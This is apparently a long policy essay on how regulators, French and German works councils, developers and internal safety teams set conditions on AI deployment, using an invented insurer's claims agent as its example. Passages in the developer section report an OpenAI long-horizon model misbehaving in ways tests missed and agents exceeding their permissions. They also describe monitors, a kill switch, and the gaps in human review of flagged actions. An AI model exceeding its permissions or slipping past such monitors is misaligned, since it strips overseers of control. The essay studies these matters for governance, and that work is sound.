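The American government has set stricter conditions for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that largely determines decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and give those affected a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements.

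This covers more of the complementary investments than Colorado's new law does, and its sanction is right for a control point. But each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and that officer works for the agency that wants the system, though the agency has to report any waiver to the White House.

Banks have the longest experience of supervising models. In 2011, American regulators published guidance on how banks should test their models, have independent staff check them, and monitor the results. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other regulators replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers largely the same topics, including models that banks buy from outside suppliers, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

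The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults but not an agent that moves customers' money. The OCC also states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, so examiners have nothing to withhold from a bank that does. German supervisors, by contrast, could refuse the capital savings that banks wanted when approving their models.

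There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out of the guidance. The old guidance suited models that turn data into a number, which a bank can compare with what happened later. An agent takes many different actions, and a supervisor who applied the old tests to it might get a lot of documentation that revealed little about its mistakes. The regulators planned to ask banks and others how to handle AI, including agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must meanwhile work out these risks for themselves. General banking law still applies, so a regulator could act after an agent had caused serious losses, but by then it would be late to set conditions on the agent's design.

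### How a French works council stopped an insurer's AI tools

French labour law, though not written for AI, provides the strongest example of a rule stopping a deployment. A company with at least 50 employees must have a works council of elected staff representatives, the *comité social et économique*. The employer must consult the council before introducing new technology and cannot go ahead until the consultation ends, although the council's opinion is only advisory.

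In January 2024 an insurer told its works council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. An unofficial summary of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's 2025 order, *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*, identifies the insurer as MetLife Europe and the tools as Finovox, Synthesia, Notify, Semji and MetIQ. The council asked several times for a formal consultation. The company replied that it only had to inform the council, according to the law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*.

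The council sued MetLife in June 2024. In September the company opened a consultation but continued to roll out the tools, and in November the council went back to court. MetLife argued that it was still running a pilot and had not deployed the tools. The judge ruled that the pilot was a first stage of deployment because employees were already using the tools, some of them for several months. On 14 February 2025, the court suspended the tools until the consultation was over. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the company was also fined.

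Refusing to consult delayed MetLife much longer than consulting would have. Consultation takes one month, or two if the council brings in an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. If MetLife had started in January 2024, it could probably have finished by the end of March, even with an expert. Instead, it had to stop using tools that staff had already built into their work.

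A works council, unlike a regulator, is inside the firm, so its members could see colleagues using the new tools before the consultation had finished. The court could then order the company to stop, which meant that withholding its opinion gave the council leverage even though the opinion was not binding. France did not need a new inspectorate for this because each large employer already had a council with a reason to check.

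Other courts have followed. In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered a press group to stop using generative AI tools until it had consulted its works council, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal issued the same order to a specialist media company that had given its journalists an assistant for transcribing recordings, correcting text and suggesting headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that a technology can be new to a company even if the rest of its industry already uses it. It made no difference that some journalists had been using AI on their own initiative.

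Judges are still working out the limits of this duty. In February 2026 a lower court in Paris held that an employer could introduce Copilot 365, Microsoft's general office assistant, without a consultation because the project was not important enough, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. The Court of Appeal's broad reading of "new technology" three months later makes that exemption look less secure, although the appeal judges also relied on how much the editorial assistant was likely to change people's jobs. An agent that takes over claims handling would change jobs far more than either assistant.

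### Agreement instead of consultation in Germany

Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that the equipment need only be capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

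This covers many AI systems, because software that logs its use usually records who used it and when. It also covers safeguards. If an insurer checks its AI agent by recording which employee reviewed each refusal, how long the review took and whether the employee changed the decision, those records would help a regulator see whether employees were really reviewing refusals or just clicking "approve". But they also measure the employee, so the council could reasonably ask the insurer to report results by team or keep them out of disciplinary cases. The council has no such say over what a statute already requires, so a clear legal duty to keep certain logs would make the safeguard harder to bargain away.

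The works council's right to consent depends on whether the employer can monitor staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring that required the council's consent. A firm that ran the same chatbot on its own systems and logged its use would probably have needed that consent. On that reasoning, an employer has fewer obligations if it supervises AI use less closely.

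### Whether the duties have changed firms' behaviour

There has been little enforcement so far. Authorities cannot yet enforce Articles 26 and 27, no firm ever had to comply with Colorado's 2024 law, and American bank examiners do not enforce the model guidance. Of the EU's three duties, only the literacy duty has applied to deployers. Lawmakers' complaint about its burden suggests that some firms spent time and money on it, but is not evidence that staff became better at using AI.

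The French cases provide some evidence of changed behaviour, though only from a few companies. MetLife opened its consultation about three months after the council first sued. In September 2025 the technology company CS Group France told its central works council about two new software tools, and the council asked for a formal consultation, an expert and a halt to the rollout. The council sued in November, and the company went further than MetLife by pausing the rollout while it waited for the ruling (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026).

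Neither company changed course until its council took it to court. That may not be typical, because firms that consult without a dispute do not appear in court records. Since the rulings, other employers have had good reason to consult early. A guide for staff representatives from the union federation Solidaires describes consultation as a central means of influencing AI.

The councils' success also answers part of the complaint about paperwork. A consultation also produces documents, but they are read by people who will have to work with the system and who can go to court if the firm starts without consulting them. An authority that receives an Article 27 assessment has less reason to read it closely. But a council's interests are narrower. MetLife's council could ask how the new tools would change its members' jobs, while French law gave the insurer's customers no equivalent right to be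 consulted about their claims.

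## Conditions that developers and internal safety teams can set

MetLife's works council needed a court order to stop tools that staff were already using. A firm's safety team, the people who check its AI systems before and during use, can refuse a deployment before anyone builds it. The developer that supplies the model can attach conditions to its use. Neither has to wait for a legislature, but the firm and the developer usually earn more if the deployment goes ahead.

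### From approval to shutdown

If the insurer's safety team is involved in the claims agent from the start, the team has five decisions to make. For each one, it should agree in advance what evidence would allow the project to continue and what evidence would return it to an earlier stage.

| Step | What the team decides | Evidence for going on | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | Which claims the agent may handle, if any | A written purpose, a manager who answers for mistakes, and the staff's own error rate | Nobody will take responsibility for a wrong refusal |
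| Limit data and permissions | What the agent can read and do | A test in which the payment system rejects requests over the limit | The agent runs on an employee's login, or needs wider access for ordinary claims |
| Run a trial alongside staff | How long the agent decides claims without affecting customers | Experts who cannot tell whose decision is whose find the agent at least as good as staff | High overall accuracy, with many mistakes in one type of claim |
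| Widen access in stages | How many claims the agent handles, and which types | A set number of rechecked claims with few enough mistakes | More successful appeals, or reviewers who miss planted errors |
| Keep a way to stop | Who can switch the agent off, and who then does the work | A rehearsal on a working day | Too few claims handlers left to take over |

During the trial, staff still decide every claim, and the agent decides the same claims in the background. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 2,000 claims, and the experts side with the agent on 65 of those. If the agent and the staff were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred. But the agent's 35 mistakes might all be refusals, while most of the staff's mistakes were overpayments. Customers would then be worse off with the agent even though it made fewer mistakes, so the team should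 compare refusals separately.

A trial cannot show how people will react once the agent's decisions count. Customers may learn which descriptions of damage the agent accepts, and staff may check a claim less carefully if they know the agent has already looked at it. The team can learn this only by letting the agent decide some real claims, and it should limit how many based on how quickly it would notice a problem.

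Suppose the agent refuses 50 claims each working day and staff recheck 10 of them. They suspend the agent if they find three or more wrongful refusals among a week's 50 checks. If 2% of refusals are wrong, a rate the insurer has decided to tolerate, this rule stops the agent unnecessarily in about 8% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 10%, staff have an 89% chance of catching the problem within a week, and by then the agent has wrongly refused about 25 people. At 500 refusals a day and the same 10 checks, staff would take just as long to notice, but the agent would have wrongly refused about 250. The team therefore has to recheck more claims, or recheck them faster, each time it gives the agent more work.

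The insurer also has to be able to process claims without the agent. If it has let most of its claims handlers go, switching the agent off will leave claims unpaid, and the safety team will hesitate to do it.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI uses similar steps for its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and the safeguards around it.

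In the research stage, the model works in an environment cut off from the internet, because OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before staff start using the model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as evading security limits, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. OpenAI also tests how easily monitors could spot misbehaviour. Before release, it runs more tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts raised during staff use.

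Earlier in 2026, some OpenAI employees had access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions, where earlier controls had judged them one at a time. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is OpenAI's own account and it gives no figures, but it makes a good case for starting with few users and close monitoring.

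Agents have sometimes exceeded their permissions, and OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system fails, the most advanced research models stop too. Deciding to give the order can take much longer. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem in a training job within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An insurer that sets up a similar system should also decide who can use it at night without approval.

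OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has passed. An internal advisory group can check its decisions, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, supervises them. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) suggests that their access is narrower than he promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. One of the organisations, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee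 the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

OpenAI's reviewers can hold up a model, but the company is unsure how much evidence they should demand. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue certain training runs of their most advanced models. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

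Anthropic's published thresholds concern what a model can do, and they cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. OpenAI has capability thresholds as well as stages. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, a level that requires stronger safeguards.

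An insurer would get more use from the stages than from a threshold for dangerous abilities, because it can control which claims its agent handles but cannot measure whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The threshold would also not address an agent that reads claims badly.

### What developers require of their customers

Developers also set conditions on how other companies use their models. The most relevant one for the insurer is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026. It lists eleven high-risk areas, including credit, hiring, medical advice and insurance. The insurance entry covers "determining the outcome of a claim". In all eleven areas, a "qualified person must meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The company using the model must tell the people affected that AI was involved.

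Insurers do not need this review when they pay a claim in full, but a person has to check a claim before the agent refuses it or pays only part of it. This covers decisions that a payment limit misses, as well as claims settlement, which the EU AI Act's high-risk list omits.

The exemption for payments is sensible because the insurer chose the agent and can absorb a wrong payment, whereas a claimant who is wrongly refused may give up. The exemption also means a fraudster needs to fool only the agent, but the insurer can limit that risk by capping the amount the agent may pay.

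Deciding whether a person is really reviewing something is harder. If an insurer has 400 refusals a day and one reviewer who works eight hours without a break, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each claim. A reviewer with the right qualifications and full authority to overrule the agent might still have no time to open the file. The policy also exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. A summary that lists every reason to refuse a claim and none to pay it would have much the same effect as a recommendation, but the insurer could argue that the rule did not apply.

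OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) similarly barred "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed thirteen such areas, including insurance. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International that such restrictions apply to its commercial users. Its rules for ChatGPT's agent mode also forbid automated decisions in sensitive areas "without human involvement". This is looser than requiring "review", because a person who only started the agent was arguably involved.

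Governments can get different terms. Anthropic may write contracts that adapt its restrictions to an agency's public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's published principles for national security work rule out support for mass domestic surveillance and for decisions to use force made without appropriate human judgement.

Customers can push back on a developer's conditions, and large ones have leverage. In February 2026, according to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas (2026), the Pentagon treated Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons as a supply-chain concern, which could make it harder for federal buyers to choose Anthropic's products. An insurer is unlikely to have that much leverage, but a developer with several rivals may still be reluctant to lose a big customer over a review rule.

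Developers control access to their strongest models more tightly. OpenAI gives vetted security specialists more capable tools through a programme called Daybreak, and runs a similar programme, Rosalind, for life sciences. Anthropic offers verification programmes in the same two fields and adjusts safeguards for approved applicants. These customers must qualify before they get the extra capabilities, whereas an insurer can connect a model to its claims and is trusted to arrange human review itself. Developers could also require approval for high-risk decisions, by asking an insurer to describe its reviewers and their workload before letting its agent refuse anyone. However, they would have to check thousands of ordinary businesses, and a rival that skipped the check would be easier to buy from.

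### Whether anyone enforces the terms

Anthropic can warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access. The company looks for misuse, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that it found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using its model Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites.

Evidence that any developer enforces human review is much harder to find. Fake news articles show up in the developer's records, but those records don't show when someone skips a review. OpenAI's statement to Amnesty describes what its rules forbid but is not evidence that customers comply.

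A contract could make the rule easier to check, for example by requiring the insurer to report each month how many refusals the agent recommended, how many people reviewed them and how often the reviewers changed the outcome. The developer could then question an insurer that has one reviewer for 400 refusals a day. Sampling individual claims would reveal more, but the developer would have to read customers' private files, which privacy law might not allow.

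Developers can also change their terms quickly. Anthropic announced its current policy on 8 October and applied it five weeks later. Its 2025 update had limited the high-risk requirements to "consumer-facing" output and excluded dealings between businesses. The new text covers anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation, which makes it clearer that an insurer's back office has to comply. The new policy also loosened other rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list and that political campaigns no longer face a complete ban on personalised vote targeting. A regulator could reasonably welcome the insurance rule but should not rely on it alone to protect claimants, since Anthropic could withdraw it with five weeks' notice.

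### How safety teams lose leverage

Safety teams most often need the authority to say no, and their position in the company affects whether they have it. A team that can only advise has to persuade the executives who want the launch. A committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, and it has at least slowed some down. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information many other times. This testimony is better evidence of the committee's authority than a written mandate, but it doesn't show how many models the committee should have delayed.

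Commercial pressure can also reach a safety team through reorganisation. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI disputes this, and told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Working inside other teams can help safety staff by letting them hear about projects earlier, but it weakens them if their pay and promotion depend on a manager with a launch date, so the reporting line OpenAI describes matters.

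In a survey of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company answered that outsiders had finished testing its model only after its own staff were using it broadly. Another had completed only some of the outside tests by that stage. Two answers cannot show what is typical, but a model first touches real systems when staff use it, and a bad test result after that means taking away a tool they have come to rely on. MetLife was in the same position when the court ruled that its pilot already counted as deployment.

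A deadline can do similar damage without anybody overruling the safety team. If the insurer promises its board an agent by 1 March and the engineers finish connecting it four weeks late, a six-week trial becomes a two-week one. The report to the board can still truthfully say that the team ran a trial. The shortfall becomes visible if the trial's length is set by the number of claims that experts must compare instead of by the calendar. Executives can still launch early, but they have to decide openly to accept less evidence.

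Surveys of ordinary firms are a weak guide to how common these problems are. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* describes a 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 business leaders by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton. Respondents could give up to three organisational reasons why AI was underperforming or failing, and 46% named governance or compliance barriers, compared with 31% for training and 23% for data readiness. Only 11% thought risk and compliance was the function that most needed attention, while 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days.

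Grant Thornton, which sells advice on such matters, interprets the results as showing that firms with good governance move faster. But successful firms may have more money to spend on governance. The answer "governance barriers" is also ambiguous, because some of the executives who chose it may have wanted better controls, while others may have been complaining about the safety team.

A developer's terms can help a team in that position even if the developer never checks compliance. An adviser who cannot block the insurer's launch can still point out that refusing claims without review would breach the contract, and that the insurer could lose access to the model as a result. Executives may find this easier to accept than a colleague's opinion about risk. The argument works only while the insurer depends on that developer, so it fails if the insurer switches to a model it can download and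 run itself.

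## Uses of AI that never pass through these investments

An insurer's safety team can block an AI claims agent because engineers need the team's permission to connect it to the payment system. A criminal who uses AI to break into the same insurer doesn't need that permission, and has no staff to train or workflow to redesign. Several lawful uses of AI also skip these steps. Developers use their own models to build the next ones, people use chatbots at home, employees use tools their employer never approved, and suppliers add AI to software that firms already own.

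### Attackers

In the autumn of 2026, several governments reported a rise in cyberattacks in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. By November, CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes such campaigns against targets worldwide, beginning no later than October. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September.

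None of these agencies published a count, and CISA declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The NCSC also finds the current tools easy to detect, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of these attacks than of attacks by skilled people working quietly.

Fraud figures are firmer but older. In 2025, Americans sent the FBI 22,364 complaints involving AI and reported losing $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). These made up about 2% of all internet crime complaints and 4% of the losses, so the average AI-related loss of about $40,000 was roughly twice the overall average. The true total is probably higher, because victims can report AI only if they recognise it.

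The agencies agree that AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster and more numerous. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives an example in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. The attacker needed a subscription and some targets, but not the months of preparation that an insurer needs.

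### Whether resilience is enough

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the danger from a new capability depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They want governments to shift that balance by strengthening resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is internet security. When worms began to spread through networks, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that for a while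 teenagers could bring down major websites.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to nonproliferation by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which have a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. To enforce a similar regime for AI, governments would have to license models and restrict the ones people can download, and they expect such demands to grow with each advance. They prefer to put defenses at the later steps an attacker must take, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to prevent biological attacks.

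The autumn's attacks support Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about restricting access. The NCSC attributes attackers' low costs largely to widely available attack software, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones. The vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest cybersecurity tools doesn't cover open models, and illegal resellers can get around it. Vetting may still delay attackers, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede could help in the short run.

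The case for resilience also seems strong in principle. The NCSC believes ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen, and it expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

But the good practice is not new, and organisations had years to adopt it. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", with firms running outdated systems and putting off upgrades to save money. A hospital that replaces such a system has to make complementary investments too, because it must move its records, rearrange its work and retrain its staff. It needs to make more of them if it wants to defend itself with AI. GAO's experts list cost, a shortage of AI skills and difficult integration among the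 obstacles. The need for these investments therefore delays defenders while attackers go ahead.

This is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan because their own theory of slow diffusion predicts it. They do not expect resilience to develop automatically, and they attribute its neglect partly to the federal government's difficulty coordinating agencies and passing ordinary laws. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Resilience may still be the best policy if restrictions on access fail within months, but a few months' warning helps a large technology company much more than a school.

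Some governments have begun to fund AI for cyber defence. Britain has allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses across its infrastructure and economy, and £60 million to the first phase of a network of defensive AI agents. In an earlier trial, the government used AI to search its own networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues". It also plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products, which would make suppliers responsible for security instead of every hospital and school. Legislation has been slower, and a bill to strengthen the cybersecurity rules for essential services was still in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to UK Parliament POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

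Conditions on deployers can help here indirectly. CISA urges organisations to give every account the minimum permissions it needs, and the NCSC warns that AI can find a forgotten key in minutes. If a regulator required the insurer's claims agent to use short-lived tokens instead of a permanent key, a thief who stole a token could do little with it.

### Developers using their own models

AI companies have changed their own work far faster than their customers have. In February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the share started at 3%, the logistic method used earlier gives a growth rate of 3.9 a year, and the share takes just over a year to go from 10% to 90%. The share of American businesses that use AI for anything at all will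 take about nine years to cover the same range. The share of code and the share of businesses are different measures, but the share of code better reflects how deeply AI has entered the work.

Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, grouped them into categories and had Claude models rate each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Because Anthropic used its own product to rate that product, the rapid change is more informative than the exact percentage.

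The insurer's list of requirements explains the speed. Anthropic's engineers get a new model before any customer does, and they do not have to negotiate a contract with its supplier. The company already owns the code the model works on and decides what the model may change. Its staff know what models are good at. They can run automated tests on much of what Claude writes, while an insurer may not learn for months that its agent refused a valid claim. Engineers who run into a limitation can sometimes fix the model or the software around it, whereas the insurer can only ask its supplier for a fix.

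Even so, other parts of the work limit how much Anthropic gains from faster coding. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Two months later, it judged in a risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both can be true if coding is only part of the work. Suppose it took 40% of a project's time and became eight times as fast, while the rest stayed the same. The project would then take 65% of its original time (60% + 5%), making it only about 1.5 times as fast. Deciding which experiments to run and waiting for their results would take up most of the remaining time.

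Claude is improving at some of those decisions too. When Anthropic tested it on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Narayanan regards recursive self-improvement as the main development that could overturn his framework. Anthropic does not think it has reached recursive self-improvement and does not consider it inevitable, but a rule that applies only once firms reorganise would not slow it.

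For now, the main control is the developer's supervision. Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in all. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week. People examine only the 50 or so highest-priority records, so a serious problem that the software ranked 500th would probably not reach a person that way.

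In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and track the paper's measurements. This would let outsiders see the work but would not in itself give them the power to stop it. Governments could get that power through computing hardware, the control point that Sastry and colleagues favour, because AI research at this level needs large numbers of chips.

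### People using AI on their own

More than a billion people use AI, and an individual with a phone can do so without the workflow redesign, data systems or staff training that a firm needs. For example, any patient at an NHS hospital could have asked a chatbot about a cough while the hospital was still connecting its chest-scan tool.

Individuals also skip the gradual handover of decisions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A study of roughly 250,000 conversations found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). The sample included Claude Code, a programming tool, so much of this was probably paid work. The users of one company's products also may not be typical. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that people avoid delegating important matters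 to AI.

The developer is a good control point here by the four properties used earlier. It can see the conversations on its own service, close accounts and count its users. A few companies also supply most of the popular chatbots. A developer can change how its chatbot answers medical questions for everybody, which no rule about hospitals could do. A regulator could therefore require tests before a launch and after major changes. Product liability law might add pressure by making developers pay for injuries, but it mostly applies after the harm has happened, and a patient who delayed seeing a doctor may struggle to prove that the chatbot was the reason. Neither approach does much about a model that someone has downloaded to a laptop.

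Some of the harm will be spread thinly over many people, with no single incident for a regulator to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that their original essay should have been clearer about the role of resilience in such cases. Resilience might mean that doctors routinely ask patients what advice chatbots have already given them.

### Employees without approval

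Staff often start using AI before their employer does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, in the Census Bureau's second supplement, workers used AI at 23% of firms, compared with 18% for business use. The gap widens to nine points when firms are weighted by employment.

The five-point gap understates how often staff used AI at firms that had not adopted it, because some firms had adopted AI while their workers did not use it in their own tasks. If 4% of firms were in that position, the other 14% that had adopted AI would also have had workers using it, leaving 9% of firms where staff used it but the business had not adopted it. Many of those employers may have been happy with this, since somebody at the firm knew enough to report it to the Census Bureau. The survey would miss any use that staff kept secret, so it cannot measure unapproved use directly.

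Most of this use is limited. The most common tasks were writing, analysing documents and searching for information, and 65% of firms used AI for three tasks or fewer. Even so, the documents might be job applications or medical files. An employer can offer an approved tool and block others on its own computers, but it cannot block them on an employee's phone. Anthropic's requirement for human review also applies to individual users, though the company may not be able to tell that an account belongs to a manager choosing whom to interview.

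Older laws apply whichever tool a manager uses, so an employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law even if a chatbot suggested it. One employee can also handle only so many applications this way, because someone has to paste in each one and read each answer. A manager who wants to process 10,000 will probably ask the IT department to connect the chatbot to the recruitment system, and the firm can then refuse or set conditions.

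### AI inside software that firms already own

Suppose the insurer's claims software vendor releases a routine update that shows a suggested decision beside each claim. The software can already read the claim records, and the staff already have accounts and look at that screen all day. The insurer made those investments years ago for a different purpose, so almost nothing would delay the new feature.

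No good figure exists for how commonly businesses use AI inside other products, because neither the Census survey nor Ramp's payment records reliably capture it. Some businesses that use AI while their workers do not may be using it this way, but they may also just have a chatbot on their website.

The software supplier is the obvious party to regulate, because one of its updates can reach thousands of insurers. The EU's duties for high-risk systems will apply to suppliers as well as deployers, and the exemption for older systems should not help a company that first adds AI to its recruitment software in 2028. A claims feature, like a claims agent, would probably fall outside those duties. French consultation rules may not help much either, if courts treat a small feature as they treated Copilot 365 in February 2026.

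A simple rule could restore the control point that the update removed. The supplier would have to keep any feature that recommends decisions about people switched off until a named person at the firm turned it on. The firm would then have to decide whether to use the feature, and an inspector could ask who decided and what they checked first. Some firms would click "accept" without reading anything, but they could no longer say they hadn't known about the feature.

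### What established organisations still have to build

These investments remain a useful control point where an established organisation wants AI to make large numbers of consequential decisions. An insurer that wants to use AI to refuse thousands of claims a month needs a system that reads its records and acts on them, and a chatbot in a browser is not enough. The same is true of a bank that decides on loans or a government agency that decides who gets benefits.

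These organisations are also easier to find than six million American firms of every size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60% of very large firms in finance, professional services and information were already using AI in the winter of 2025–26. Banks and insurers are licensed and regularly inspected, so their supervisors can ask about a planned system without creating a new register. Many would be asking before a firm used AI for more than helping staff with their tasks. Two thirds of the American businesses that used AI had not gone further than that, although the share may have fallen since.

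If the rule applies only when a firm connects an agent to its records, an insurer could avoid it by having staff copy difficult claims into a chatbot and accept whatever the chatbot recommends. Colorado's test of whether a tool materially influences the decision is harder to avoid this way. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring an explanation and a human review for every refusal that AI influenced, plus tests, logs and permission limits once the insurer connects an agent.

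## Weighing a condition against the delay it causes: a worked example

Tests, logs and trained reviewers cost money, and a firm that has to arrange them first will often launch later. That delay can also do harm. If Miller and Tucker are right, some newborns died because privacy laws slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic health records. A regulator can use a cost-benefit calculation to weigh the benefits of these requirements against the harm from delay and other costs. The calculation adds up all gains and losses, whoever they fall on.

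### An invented insurer

This example uses invented figures for an invented American health insurer that handles 100,000 claims a month. An AI agent would save the insurer $600,000 a month in staff costs, but would wrongly deny 0.6% of claims that its staff would have paid. Each wrongful denial costs the claimant $400 in wasted time, late fees and postponed treatment. The regulator can let the insurer launch now, or first require a trial and trained reviewers. That condition would cost $800,000, delay the launch by four months and cut these wrongful denials to 0.2%.

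The $400 leaves out the payment the claimant should have received, because the insurer keeps that money and the claimant's loss cancels the insurer's gain in the total. Over 24 months, the two options compare as follows.

| Step | No condition | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful denials a month | 600 | 200 |
| Cost to claimants a month, at $400 each | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| Net benefit a month ($600,000 minus that cost) | $360,000 | $520,000 |
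| Months in use | 24 | 20 |
| Net benefit while in use | $8.64 million | $10.4 million |
| Trial and training | $0 | $0.8 million |
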